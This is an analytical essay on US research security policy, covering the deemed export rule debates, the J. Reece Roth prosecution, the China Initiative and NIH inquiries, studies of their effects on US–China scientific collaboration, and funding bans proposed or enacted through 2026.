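In 2004 the inspectors general of several departments reviewed whether the deemed export rule worked. The Commerce inspector general's office visited nine leading universities and found that most had never considered whether teaching someone to use a controlled machine could be an export. Two had fermenters of 250 and 300 litres that any student, researcher or employee could usually use. At a federal standards laboratory, the inspectors found a type of machine tool that can make parts for missiles and uranium centrifuges. It was unclear which of the laboratory's roughly 45 foreign guest researchers had access to the tool or its manual.

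The inspectors blamed the word "and" in the definition of use. Hardly anyone operates, installs, maintains, repairs, overhauls and refurbishes the same machine, so a rule that required all six activities would almost never apply. They recommended replacing "and" with "or", so that operating a controlled machine would be enough to trigger the rule. They also wanted licences to depend on where a person was born, so that someone from a country of concern couldn't avoid review by becoming a citizen of a friendly one. And they worried that anybody could claim they intended to publish and later change their mind.

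The universities replied in *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004), which COGR wrote with the Association of American Universities. They had assumed that using equipment for fundamental research was exempt, and said the government's interpretation "eviscerates" the exclusion. Universities would have had to check their equipment against the list, find out who used it and keep unlicensed foreigners from using it. The list included satellite-positioning equipment and other routine items that shops sold without such checks. In a separate comment letter, COGR objected that the inspector general had given no evidence that visa screening and classification were inadequate.

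The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for public comments in March 2005 and received 311, including submissions from 88 academic institutions. It dropped the proposals in *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2006). The bureau kept citizenship as the test because acquiring a new nationality shows allegiance in a way that a place of birth does not. It kept the word "and" because the control came from Cold War fears of reverse engineering, and it believed someone needed knowledge of all six activities to copy or improve a machine.

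The bureau's reasoning on use is only partly convincing. Its claim about the six activities is plausible if the only risk is that someone copies the equipment, but a user can misuse a fermenter without knowing how to build one. The universities had a stronger argument about evidence, because the inspectors had found no case of anyone illegally passing on use technology. However, the universities had not measured the burden of the change either. Most commenters who predicted a heavy burden did not say how many controlled items they had, and some companies said they already read the definition as "or" and expected little change.

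### The Advisory Committee

The bureau received so many comments that it sought a wider review. The Secretary of Commerce appointed the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, with members from universities, industry and the intelligence services. In *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), the committee concluded unanimously that the rule no longer served its purpose and needed replacing.

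Its main reason was that the United States had lost the technological dominance of earlier decades. A foreign researcher refused knowledge in America could often get it elsewhere, and no other member of the multilateral export control groups had a deemed export rule. Other countries relied mostly on visas and intelligence. The committee also found the rule easy to evade. Two people could each learn three of the six activities and between them know everything about a controlled machine, without either needing a licence.

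The committee proposed to "build high walls around small fields". Outside experts would review the control list every year and remove anything without serious military consequences. Knowledge readily available abroad would need no licence, and fundamental research would stay excluded. Universities and companies with good compliance records could become "Trusted Entities" and make many decisions themselves. For the few technologies still controlled, however, officials would scrutinise people more closely, considering their birthplace, former residences and activities to judge their loyalties. The committee accepted part of the inspector general's case on nationality but rejected the broad control of equipment.

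The committee considered relying on classification alone, as NSDD-189 might suggest, and rejected the idea because classification ignores commercial competition and officials might classify too much if they had no other tool. It also doubted that visa staff could judge fast-moving technology. But its own plan asked the government to assess loyalty, which is hard to do fairly or accurately. Twelve business organisations led by the National Foreign Trade Council also questioned whether the recommendations were practical (NFTC, 2008). The regulations still use a person's most recent citizenship or residence, so the committee's main redesign never took effect.

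The committee's licensing figures, by federal fiscal year, show how rarely officials refused anyone.

| Year | Applications | Approved | Returned without a decision | Rejected | Processing days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 706 | 84% | 16% | 4 | 87 |
| 2003 | 846 | 92% | 7% | 9 | 62 |
| 2004 | 995 | 87% | 13% | 6 | 42 |
| 2005 | 707 | 89% | 10% | 4 | 40 |
| 2006 | 865 | 87% | 13% | 1 | 40 |
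| 2007 | 1,056 | 85% | 14% | under 1% | 40 |

From 2002 to 2006, officials rejected 24 of about 4,100 licence applications. Three companies had submitted 54% of those processed recently, and most applications concerned telecommunications, electronics and fast computers. Most approvals came with conditions on what the foreign employee could see, so the low refusal rate does not prove that the licences were pointless. But nobody routinely checked whether employers obeyed the conditions. The bureau started a monitoring programme in 2006 and ended it after 2007, citing its budget and other priorities.

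GAO's *Export Controls* (2011), an audit for Congress, found that between 2004 and 2009 the government approved about 1.05 million skilled-worker visas in technical fields for people from 13 countries of concern, while deemed export licences covered 3,178 people from the same countries. Many of those workers never handled controlled technology and others were covered by an exclusion, so the gap does not measure violations. GAO had better evidence of confusion about the rules. On the bureau's advice, the National Institutes of Health applied for 37 licences. The bureau spent 17 months processing the applications, then told the institutes that they no longer needed to apply.

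### The prosecution of J. Reece Roth

The case that most alarmed universities was the prosecution of J. Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee. The government prosecuted him under the Arms Export Control Act, which covers military items, rather than under the Commerce Department's rules. Like those rules, the Act requires a licence to give technical data to a foreigner inside the United States. In the Air Force history *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, Kidwell therefore calls Roth's conviction the first for a "deemed" export.

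Roth studied plasma, an electrically charged gas that can change how air flows over a wing. In 2004 the Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company partly owned by Roth, to develop plasma devices for steering small military drones. Roth worked on the project as a consultant and signed a subcontract for its second phase acknowledging that export controls applied. The contract barred foreign nationals from the work.

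Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants for that phase, an American, Truman Bonds, and a Chinese national, Xin Dai. The company's Daniel Sherman objected, so they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. But Dai eventually got access to the project's weekly reports. Dai also worked with the Force Stand, a device built to test the plasma equipment, and an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to it several times.

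When Roth wanted Nourgostar to take over from Dai, the university's export control officer examined the project. Roth argued that the subject was already in the public domain, but the officer concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it abroad. In May 2006 Roth went to China to lecture, carrying a printed project report, a flash drive with more reports and a laptop with a related funding proposal. Nobody opened the electronic files there, but Roth had Dai send a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account.

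In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of one count of conspiracy, fifteen of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and one of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

Roth appealed, arguing among other things that the data was not military because the team planned to test the devices on a commercially available aircraft first. Judge Boyce Martin (2011), writing for the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Roth*, rejected this argument because the project's final aim was a military drone and the arms regulations covered every stage of the work towards it. A university group that agrees to adapt an AI safety method for a particular weapon could face the same problem from its first experiment, even if it tested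 the method only on civilian systems.

Roth also argued that, to be convicted, a defendant must know that the items are on the official list of munitions. The court held that it is enough to know that the conduct is unlawful. This still offers some protection to researchers who make honest mistakes, since the jury had to acquit anyone who acted in good faith. Roth had signed the subcontract and received explicit warnings, which made a good-faith defence hard to sustain.

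The Supreme Court declined to hear Roth's case on 3 October 2011, as JD Supra's *Prison Time and Export Controls* reported. He began his sentence in 2012 and left prison in February 2015.

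## 2018 to 2022: the prosecutions of academics and what they did to research

Roth went to prison for passing on controlled military data. Few of the academics charged after 2018 faced a similar accusation. Prosecutors usually alleged that a professor had hidden a job, contract or grant in China from the university or the federal agency that funded the research.

### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage. It created no new crimes but set case priorities for federal prosecutors and the FBI. The Department of Justice (2021) listed ten goals for the programme, most of them about companies, foreign investment, supply chains and unregistered lobbying. Two concerned universities. The department wanted to teach them about Chinese influence on campus and to develop a strategy for "non-traditional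 collectors", meaning people such as laboratory researchers who are not professional spies but whom a foreign state draws into passing on technology.

In about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions, the department alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That figure depends partly on where prosecutors look, but some of the cases were serious. Li Chen and Yu Zhou, a married couple who worked as hospital researchers, received 30 and 33 months in prison for conspiring to steal research on children's diseases and sell it in China. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage.

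Convictions of this kind usually require a trade secret, information that is valuable because its owner keeps it confidential. University researchers publish most of what they find, so there is often no trade secret to steal, and the export rules do not cover published research. A professor can therefore teach a published method in Wuhan without breaking trade secret law or the export rules.

A professor who legally collaborates with foreign researchers may still break the law by denying it on a form. It is a crime to lie knowingly to a federal agency about something that could affect its decisions. Prosecutors can also treat a dishonest grant application as wire fraud, the use of electronic communications to get money or property by deceit. Andrew Lelling, then the US attorney in Massachusetts, told reporters that collaborating with foreign researchers was legal but lying about it was not,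 according to Courthouse News.

The hidden ties often came from Chinese talent programmes, which recruit scientists working abroad. The best known, Thousand Talents, began in 2008. Mazzocco and Mei (2022) wrote in *How U.S.-China Tensions Have Hurt American Science* that its lack of transparency, and the practice of drawing grants or salaries in both countries at once, added to fears that China was using it to take sensitive technology. According to ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative*, the US government described generous pay, prestigious titles and custom-built laboratories in a November 2020 report, but acknowledged that joining such a programme is not necessarily illegal.

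American funders had an ordinary reason to ask about all this, which was to check whether an applicant had time for the project and whether somebody else was already paying for it. A researcher who conceals a full-time job abroad defeats that check even if he or she transfers no technology.

### The inquiries by the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had begun its own inquiries a few months earlier. Its director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities on 20 August 2018 asking them to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. NIH then contacted universities about particular scientists. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reports that the inquiries had reached 214 scientists at 93 institutions by July 2021, and that 90% of the inquiries concerned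 activities in China or resources from there.

Few of these scientists went to court, but many lost their jobs. Mazzocco and Mei report that at least 54 of the 189 scientists NIH had asked about by 2020 lost theirs. By the end of 2021, NIH reported that nearly 100 had quit or been fired, according to *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter* (Thomas, 2022). That is about four times the number of academics the Justice Department charged.

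A university can dismiss a researcher without proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it has strong reason to keep a large funder happy. It may also be liable itself. The Van Andel Research Institute paid $5.5m in December 2019 to settle allegations that it had not told NIH about Chinese grants to two of its researchers. Randy Katz, then Berkeley's vice chancellor for research, told lawmakers that a researcher Katz had concluded was innocent still agreed to stop applying for grants for a time to avoid displeasing the agency.

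NSF's inspector general, Allison Lerner, had 20 staff, and research security took up more than 60% of their caseload. By 2021 their investigations had led to 24 grant suspensions and 16 terminations.

Many of the omissions were real. Mazzocco and Mei note that NIH found misreporting in scientists' grant reports. They add that weak university oversight probably contributed, and that some fields had been under pressure for years to collaborate more with other countries.

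### Four prosecutions

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a nanotechnology researcher at MIT, with wire fraud, making a false statement and failing to report a foreign bank account. They alleged that when applying for a Department of Energy grant, Chen had left out Chinese contracts, appointments and awards, including work as an "overseas expert" at the request of the Chinese consulate in New York.

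Prosecutors dropped the case a year later. *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins on the Dismissal* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2022) says that new information about materiality had left the office unable to meet its burden of proof. A false statement is material if it could influence an official decision. The Department of Energy had reportedly told prosecutors that Chen did not have to disclose the activities, and that knowing about them would not have changed its decision to fund him. Prosecutors could have asked the department about this before they charged him. MIT supported Chen, but his research group broke up in the meantime as its postdoctoral researchers moved elsewhere. He had refused a deal that did not require a guilty plea, partly because he feared it would not clear his name.

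Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, also won on materiality, though he had concealed far more. The Tenth Circuit's *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (2024) describes how the case began with a visiting scholar who was angry about an authorship dispute. She demanded $300,000 from Tao, threatened to report him as a "tech spy", and reported him when he ignored her. The FBI found no espionage, but it found that Tao had applied to a Chinese talent programme and that Fuzhou University had sent him a draft contract for a full-time, five-year post.

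Tao told one colleague that staying silent would be "problematic" if anybody looked into it, and told another that the offer came from a German university. He recruited researchers for a laboratory in Fuzhou, arranged a semester without teaching at Kansas, and in September 2018 left the disclosure section of his annual university form blank. He flew to China that December and spent most of his time there until his arrest in August 2019. The government had no direct evidence that he and Fuzhou finalised a contract.

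Prosecutors brought ten charges and dropped two before the trial in March 2022. The jury acquitted Tao on four counts and convicted him on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions because the government had not proved a scheme to take anyone's money or property. For the false statement, the judge sentenced him to time served and two years of supervised release.

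The Tenth Circuit reversed that conviction too, by two votes to one. The majority assumed that the form was false but held that the falsehood was not material, because no federal decision was pending that it could have influenced. Both agencies had approved Tao's grants before he submitted the form, and the university never applied for more. The dissenting judge thought it enough that the agencies would want such information when they award grants. Because the majority's reasoning depends on timing, it would not protect a researcher who hid the same job while a proposal was under review.

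Anming Hu's case concerned Congress's ban on NASA spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, had two NASA-funded projects and a part-time contract with Beijing University of Technology that offered about $4,700 a month for at least two months' work a year. In February 2020 the government indicted him on three counts of wire fraud and three of causing false statements. He had repeatedly stated on the University of Tennessee's yearly forms that he had no outside job.

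After the trial, a judge acquitted Hu on every count. The judge reasoned in *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, 2021) that fraud requires an intent to harm the victim, and NASA had received the research it paid for. A NASA investigator had testified that the agency was satisfied with the work and that Hu "did not steal money". Prosecutors also had not proved that Hu knew the ban covered him. NASA had issued guidance that Chinese universities counted as Chinese companies, but nobody showed that Hu saw it, and his university had told him that the ban did not apply to its staff.

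Hu's behaviour fitted that reading better than the government's. He had sent the university a letter from a Chinese collaborator with one NASA application, and his annual activity reports listed papers that gave both affiliations. The FBI agent in charge had not read all of those reports. The agent had opened the case on a suspicion of economic espionage that was never substantiated, and had to learn how NASA grants worked during the investigation. The university had fired Hu when he could not renew his permission to work, and later promised to rehire and compensate him.

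A jury found Charles Lieber, the former head of Harvard's chemistry department, guilty of lying to federal authorities about Thousand Talents and his post at Wuhan University of Technology, according to the Department of Justice's *Harvard University Professor Convicted of Making False Statements and Tax Offenses*. He had worked there as a "strategic scientist" while receiving about $15m in grants from NIH and the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *China on campus*. The jury took less than three hours to convict him on six counts, which CBS News lists as two each of making false statements, filing false tax returns and failing to report a Chinese bank account. In April 2023 the judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, two years of supervised release including six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution, according to the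 IRS (2023).

Lieber was convicted of lying to investigators and leaving Chinese income off his tax returns, which are crimes whatever the research is about. His conviction did not depend on how a grant reviewer might have read a form. The charges against Chen, Tao and Hu, however, required prosecutors to show that an omission could have influenced an agency's decision or was meant to cheat the agency, and they could not.

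### How many academics the government charged

There is no official count of academics prosecuted under the China Initiative, because the Department of Justice never defined what made a case part of the programme. Its web page listed 71 prosecutions in June 2021. APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* identified 24 scientists in 23 cases, including some that the department had not listed but the group believed belonged to the programme. Raymond, writing for Reuters in 2024, put the number of academics at about two dozen. The count depends on whether it includes hospital researchers, or visitors accused of hiding military ties on visa forms. The department dropped five of the visa cases in 2021 because the defendants had already been detained for longer than their likely sentences.

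Convictions are just as hard to count. According to ASBMB, the government's November 2020 report listed three in academic cases. In January 2022 Thomas counted Lieber's as the only conviction of an academic at trial so far. The rest were guilty pleas, which varied widely. An Ohio rheumatology professor was sentenced to 37 months in prison for false statements connected with immunology grants and had to repay more than $3.4m to NIH. Xiao-Jiang Li, a former Emory University professor, admitted only to filing a false tax return that left out income from Chinese universities. Simon Ang of the University of Arkansas pleaded guilty to lying about Chinese patents, and in exchange prosecutors dropped the charges about undisclosed business ties and talent-programme money.

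### The government's case, and why the programme ended

The effort had some basis despite its failures in court. Some researchers signed contracts with Chinese institutions and hid them, and James Lewis, a professor in West Virginia, admitted defrauding his university in connection with a Thousand Talents contract. Tao misled colleagues who could have helped him arrange a legitimate part-time post. Universities and funders cannot manage conflicts of interest they don't know about. In a bipartisan report in November 2019, a Senate subcommittee called China "the most aggressive" exploiter of American openness. In a 2021 survey that an advocacy group helped run, about 44% of scientists who were not of Chinese descent thought academic espionage by Chinese scientists was a serious problem.

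Criminal law was poorly suited to what was mostly a problem of paperwork and divided loyalties. Prosecutors had to prove intent and materiality beyond reasonable doubt, and the forms were unclear enough that Hu's university had told him a ban did not apply to him. Agencies had milder measures, such as suspending a grant or asking for a corrected form. But the NIH inquiries showed that milder measures can also end careers, with fewer safeguards for the accused.

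On 23 February 2022 Matthew Olsen, the new head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, announced the end of the China Initiative in a speech titled *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He believed that real security concerns had driven the prosecutions, but that by grouping cases under the name of one country, the department had helped create the impression that it applied a lower standard to people with Chinese ties. Scientists had also told him that the grant-fraud cases were discouraging research. His division would now supervise such cases and decide whether a civil or administrative penalty would be enough, after considering the evidence of intent and materiality and any connection to national or economic security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected an earlier omission would be less likely to face charges.

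The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, stressed the pressure behind the decision from civil liberties groups that called the programme discriminatory and from a series of critical press reports. But the change was narrower than either side suggested. Tao's trial went ahead the following month. *A Year Later, Reports of the China Initiative's "Death" May Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, by the law firm Dechert, concluded that prosecutors were still pursuing Chinese espionage and trade secret theft but had dropped the name and some of the more technical regulatory cases. The funding agencies took over policy on undisclosed ties and wrote stricter disclosure rules and, later, some outright bans.

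### Effects on American and Chinese research

Two groups of economists and political scientists have tried to measure how the crackdown affected published science. Both used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in results after a policy began between a group exposed to it and a similar group that was not. The groups can differ at the start, but the method works only if their results would have changed by the same amount without the policy.

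Jia and colleagues compared two groups of senior authors in American life sciences. The exposed group had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014, while the other had foreign co-authors but none in China. *Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) followed researchers in China, comparing those who had relied heavily on American co-authors and had no European ones with those who had relied on Europeans and had no American ones.

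| | Jia and colleagues | Aghion and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 32,056 US life scientists with co-authors in China | 23,662 Chinese researchers with US co-authors |
| Comparison group | 70,746 US life scientists with other foreign co-authors | 17,858 Chinese researchers with European co-authors |
| Years of data | 2015–2020 | 2013–2021 |
| Change in number of papers | −1.9% | about −1% |
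| Change in citations | −7.1% | −6% |

The figures for American scientists cover papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Scientists on both sides kept publishing at almost the same rate, but other researchers cited their work less.

Several details support the American result. The fall was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and on Chinese partners, where the inquiries should have had the most effect. Among exposed scientists, those of Asian descent lost more citations on papers funded by NIH or by China. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, who described lost grants, fewer Chinese students and collaborators, and a reluctance to start new projects with China. Two had lost NIH funding for years, and one had closed a laboratory.

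The study cannot separate the effects of the NIH inquiries from those of the prosecutions, which began in the same year, or of the wider trade dispute. Mazzocco and Mei point out that China was also restricting exchanges. Aghion and colleagues describe work by Flynn and others, who found that after 2018 Chinese authors cited American papers less, while Americans cited Chinese papers as before. If Chinese readers turned away from American work in general, and especially from that of their former partners, some of the 7% fall in citations would reflect a loss of readers rather than a decline in quality. Even so, the interviews strongly suggest that work in the laboratories was affected.

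The same doubt is smaller on the Chinese side, because the exposed researchers also lost citations from authors in China and in the rest of the world outside the United States and Europe. They published about 9% fewer papers in the most-cited 5% of journals. Their networks did not shrink, because they replaced their American co-authors with researchers from other countries, but the new co-authors had weaker citation records. The losses were concentrated among the most-cited third of researchers and in fields that Americans dominated, such as materials science and chemistry. An earlier study by Li and Wang, with a similar design, found a considerably smaller effect, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

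Joint work between the United States and China declined. According to Aghion and colleagues, collaborations with Americans fell from 3.5% of Chinese publications in 2017 to 2.4% in 2021, and from 12% to 7% of those in top journals. Over the same years, collaborations with Europeans stayed at 2.4% of all Chinese publications and about 6% of those in top journals.

Aghion and colleagues give two very different estimates of the loss to Chinese science as a whole. Adding up the measured losses of the exposed group gives 355 fewer top-journal papers a year, or about 1% of China's output in 2017. That leaves out every researcher who did not fit the study's strict definition. To include them, the economists multiplied the five-point fall in the American share of top-journal papers by four, which gives a loss of 20%. They used four because the total loss in the exposed group had been about four times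 the direct loss of American co-authorship, since a paper often fails when one partner drops out.

The larger estimate is poorly supported. Its multiplier comes from researchers chosen for their dependence on Americans, but many of the people it is applied to had other partners and could adapt more easily. The estimate also depends on the assumption that American policy caused the whole fall in joint papers. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between the two estimates. China's output in top journals kept rising throughout.

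It is not clear whether the United States or China lost more. The percentage losses per researcher are close, though one study covers only life sciences and the other a wider range of fields. More researchers were exposed in China, where 146,000 had American collaborators in 2018, while 99,000 American researchers had Chinese collaborators. Aghion and colleagues therefore think the total damage was probably greater in China. But when Jia and colleagues compared scientific fields across countries, American output appeared more sensitive than Chinese output. The Corson panel's claim that openness favours the United States cannot be tested by counting papers and citations, because it depends on how quickly industry uses the findings.

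### The pandemic

A little over a year after the crackdown began, Covid-19 closed laboratories and stopped most travel between China and the West. Any study that includes 2020 has to separate the effects of the crackdown from those of the pandemic.

Jia and colleagues have one year of results from before the pandemic. According to Mazzocco and Mei, Jia and colleagues' yearly estimates show that citations to the exposed scientists' biomedical papers were 9% lower in 2019 and 18% lower in 2020, relative to 2018. The 2019 figure is the best evidence that something had gone wrong before the virus spread, but papers from that year collected many of their citations during the pandemic. They also mostly reported work that researchers had started before the NIH letter, so a fall of that size came surprisingly quickly. Jia and colleagues expect the full effect to be larger because of the delay between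 research and publication.

The Chinese study relies more on an assumption, because two of its three full years after 2018 were pandemic years. Aghion and colleagues argue that the pandemic would have hurt both of their groups about equally, which is plausible because Chinese researchers were cut off from European partners too. But they note that during the pandemic American and Chinese scientists were encouraged to work together relatively more in the life sciences than in other natural sciences, and they found very little effect in medicine. The pandemic may therefore have hidden some of the damage in medicine. In physics and chemistry, their method cannot rule out that the pandemic disrupted Chinese researchers' work with American partners more than their work with European ones.

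Both studies also use "China Initiative" loosely, to mean everything that changed in 2018, including the NIH inquiries, so neither can show what the prosecutions alone did.

### Fear, caution and plans to leave

Surveys give more direct evidence of the reasons. *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* surveyed scientists at 83 leading American universities between May and July 2021, while the programme was still running. Lee and Li contacted everyone with a Chinese name and a random sample of the others, and received 1,949 responses. About half of the respondents of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of the rest. Even among US citizens of Chinese descent, the figure was 40%.

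Among scientists of Chinese descent, 19.5% had ended or suspended a collaboration with China early, compared with 11.9% of other scientists. Of everyone who had done so, 61% said they wanted to distance themselves because of the China Initiative, and 39% mentioned travel bans or visa problems. Respondents could give more than one reason. The pandemic's border closures may explain part of the 39%, but hardly any of the 61%.

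Some researchers had become far more cautious than any rule required. A computer scientist had restricted contact with Chinese collaborators because nobody could say which kinds of work were allowed. An engineer was avoiding "hot" research topics in favour of safer ones. If many people did the same, counts of papers would understate the harm, since a scientist can publish just as often on a duller subject.

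The survey is open to bias because the Committee of 100, a Chinese American advocacy organisation that opposed the programme, ran it with the University of Arizona, and because people who felt wronged may have been more willing to answer. The American Physical Society, which had less at stake, found something similar among its own members. According to Thomas, almost one in five respondents had withdrawn from work with foreign partners because of research security rules. Over three-quarters of this group said they had chosen to withdraw, and nearly half said somebody had told them to. Some physicists would no longer write recommendation letters for students applying for jobs in China.

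The evidence is thinnest on migration. In the Lee and Li survey, 42% of Chinese scientists without US citizenship said that FBI investigations or the China Initiative had affected their plans to stay, compared with 7% of other foreigners. Among international physics students and early-career researchers, more than 80% had considered a career elsewhere, and about half of those gave feeling unwelcome as a main reason. But most people who consider leaving stay. Flynn and colleagues looked at behaviour instead and concluded that the crackdown reduced the number of Chinese students enrolling in American doctoral programmes. Losing these students may matter more in the long run than losing established professors, because the students would have done much of the next decade's laboratory work.

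### Did less technology reach China?

The programme was meant to stop technology from leaking, and a loss of citations might be justified if it had succeeded. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Aghion and colleagues measured whether it did. They counted published papers, which anyone in China can read. Aghion and colleagues suggest that later research link their data to patents, which would be a closer measure of technology but would still exclude whatever a military laboratory learned and kept secret.

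They also found that the decline depended on the American partner's role. In many sciences the last author on a paper is the senior researcher who guided the project. Chinese researchers whose American partners had usually been last authors published 23% fewer papers in top journals, while those whose partners had usually been in the middle of the list, in supporting roles, saw almost no decline. This fits the view of Bucy's task force that know-how spreads mainly through teaching, so the crackdown probably interrupted some valuable teaching. Whether any of that teaching had military or commercial uses is unknown. The analysis also leaves out computer science and mathematics, where authors are often listed alphabetically.

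An earlier Committee of 100 study, cited by Lee and Li, found that only 3% of Economic Espionage Act cases over about 15 years involved possible thefts from academic institutions. That fits the Corson panel's view that little harmful leakage passed through universities. But the Act protects trade secrets, so these cases would not include transfers of unpublished methods that nobody had formally kept secret. On the other hand, according to Jia and colleagues, Stoff and Tiffert searched a publication database in 2021 and found American institutions working with Chinese partners affiliated with the military, some of which were on the Entity List. Joint papers prove that the two sides were in contact, but not that the Chinese partners learned anything they couldn't have read in published work.

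The prosecutions add little to the count. The government could bring charges over undisclosed ties without identifying any technology that had left the country, so most case files don't list any. In the two cases where agents looked for espionage, those of Tao and Hu, they found none.

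## 2021 to 2026: from disclosing foreign ties to banning collaboration

Most of the failed prosecutions concerned information that a professor had left off a form, and the first government-wide remedy was to standardise what applicants had to disclose. On 14 January 2021, six days before leaving office, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33). In it he told the agencies that fund research to collect the same facts from senior applicants: their jobs and appointments, their other research money, and any part in a foreign government's talent programme. Institutions that received more than $50m a year in federal research funds would also have to certify that they ran a research security programme, with staff training and rules on foreign travel and cybersecurity. The Biden administration kept the memorandum and, a year later, published instructions for carrying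 it out.

Under NSPM-33, researchers could still work with Chinese universities as long as they disclosed it. Officials would learn about many more foreign ties but had no common way to decide which were acceptable.

### Judging each case

Under a policy the Pentagon published in June 2023, its programme managers compare each proposal for fundamental research with a table of risk factors, such as money from a country of concern or a link to an institution on a government list. Depending on the factor and how recent it is, the manager may let the proposal through, reject it or ask for changes, such as a researcher giving up a foreign post before the grant starts.

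One of the lists the table relies on is the Section 1286 list, named after a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, uses it to name foreign institutions "engaging in problematic activities" that threaten the research it funds. The list has about 130 institutions, most in China and the rest in Russia and Iran, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

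NSF combined a narrow ban with a review. Since May 2024, it has barred members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from senior roles on its projects, according to Virginia Tech's guidance for staff, *The National Science Foundation Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures guide* (2024). The ban applies to researchers' own contracts and doesn't restrict their choice of partners. The following month, NSF announced TRUST, a framework for reviewing other concerns. Reviewers would ask whether senior researchers had current posts or funding abroad that raised concern, whether they had failed to disclose any, and whether the project had foreseeable national security uses. NSF planned to start with quantum technology and then extend the reviews to other fields.

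Both schemes were slow and depended on officials' judgement, but they let an agency treat a botanist and a rocket engineer differently even if both had a co-author in Chengdu.

### Three bans

Congress ended that discretion for the Pentagon's own grants. From fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the Pentagon may not fund fundamental research done in collaboration with institutions on the Section 1286 list.

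NSF followed with a letter to researchers dated 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. NSF announced that its money could no longer pay for research in collaboration with any entity on a set of US restricted-party lists, or with that entity's employees. Senior researchers on an NSF project could not hold a position with a listed entity, or take research support from one, during the award. They and their university would have to certify compliance when they applied. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, described the change as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban.

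On 29 May 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget published the widest proposal, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), which would rewrite the rules for nearly all federal grants. A new section, 2 CFR 200.220, would stop recipients from spending federal funds to support "a bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered country or entity. The ban would cover travel and any share of a university's overheads that could be charged to the collaboration. An agency could allow an exception if a statute expressly authorised it, or if the agency's head or a delegate found that the activity posed no risk to national security and served the national interest.

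The draft's definitions are broad. It names no countries, but defines a covered country as one that US law designates as a foreign adversary, as a "country of particular concern", or as subject to sanctions or restrictions related to national security, defence or intelligence. The State Department uses the "country of particular concern" label for severe violators of religious freedom and has applied it to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan as well as China, so the definition, read literally, would cover countries well beyond America's main rivals. A covered entity is one that a covered country owns or controls, one on certain federal lists, or one affiliated with a covered country's military, intelligence or security services.

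Suppose an American professor wants to work with two Chinese colleagues, one at Beihang University and one at Tsinghua. The Commerce Department put Beihang on its Entity List in 2001, according to iFeng's *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026), a Chinese news report on which universities the lists include. The report found no listing for Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang under their own names. NSF's ban would therefore rule out working with the Beihang colleague but probably permit working with the one at Tsinghua. The budget office's rule would exclude both, because the Chinese state runs Tsinghua. It would also apply to a ten-country project if one of the countries was China.

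Some press coverage overstated NSF's ban. SEJ's news summary *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) described it as covering "nearly all Chinese research institutions", which fits the budget office's draft much better than NSF's letter. NSF's lists do include several large civilian universities, such as Sichuan and Sun Yat-sen, along with military medical schools and hundreds of laboratories and companies.

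| Measure | Partners covered | What it restricts | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon funding ban | About 130 institutions on the Section 1286 list | Pentagon-funded fundamental research | In force since fiscal 2026 |
| NSF ban | Entities on several US lists, and their employees | NSF-funded research; senior researchers' posts and outside support | Announced, still a proposal; some reviews already apply it |
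| Budget office rule | Anything a covered country owns or controls, plus listed and military-linked entities | Any federally funded collaboration, including travel and overheads | Blocked by Congress until 11 December |

### The audits

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon also ordered 30 American institutions to review their existing academic, financial and research links with entities on the Section 1286 list and with successors to the Confucius Institutes, China's language and culture centres. They had to report by 31 August, as MeriTalk noted, which gave them two weeks at the end of the summer holidays. Each had to assess whether sensitive or export-controlled research was exposed and end problematic partnerships where appropriate. Their eligibility for future federal research money depended on doing so.

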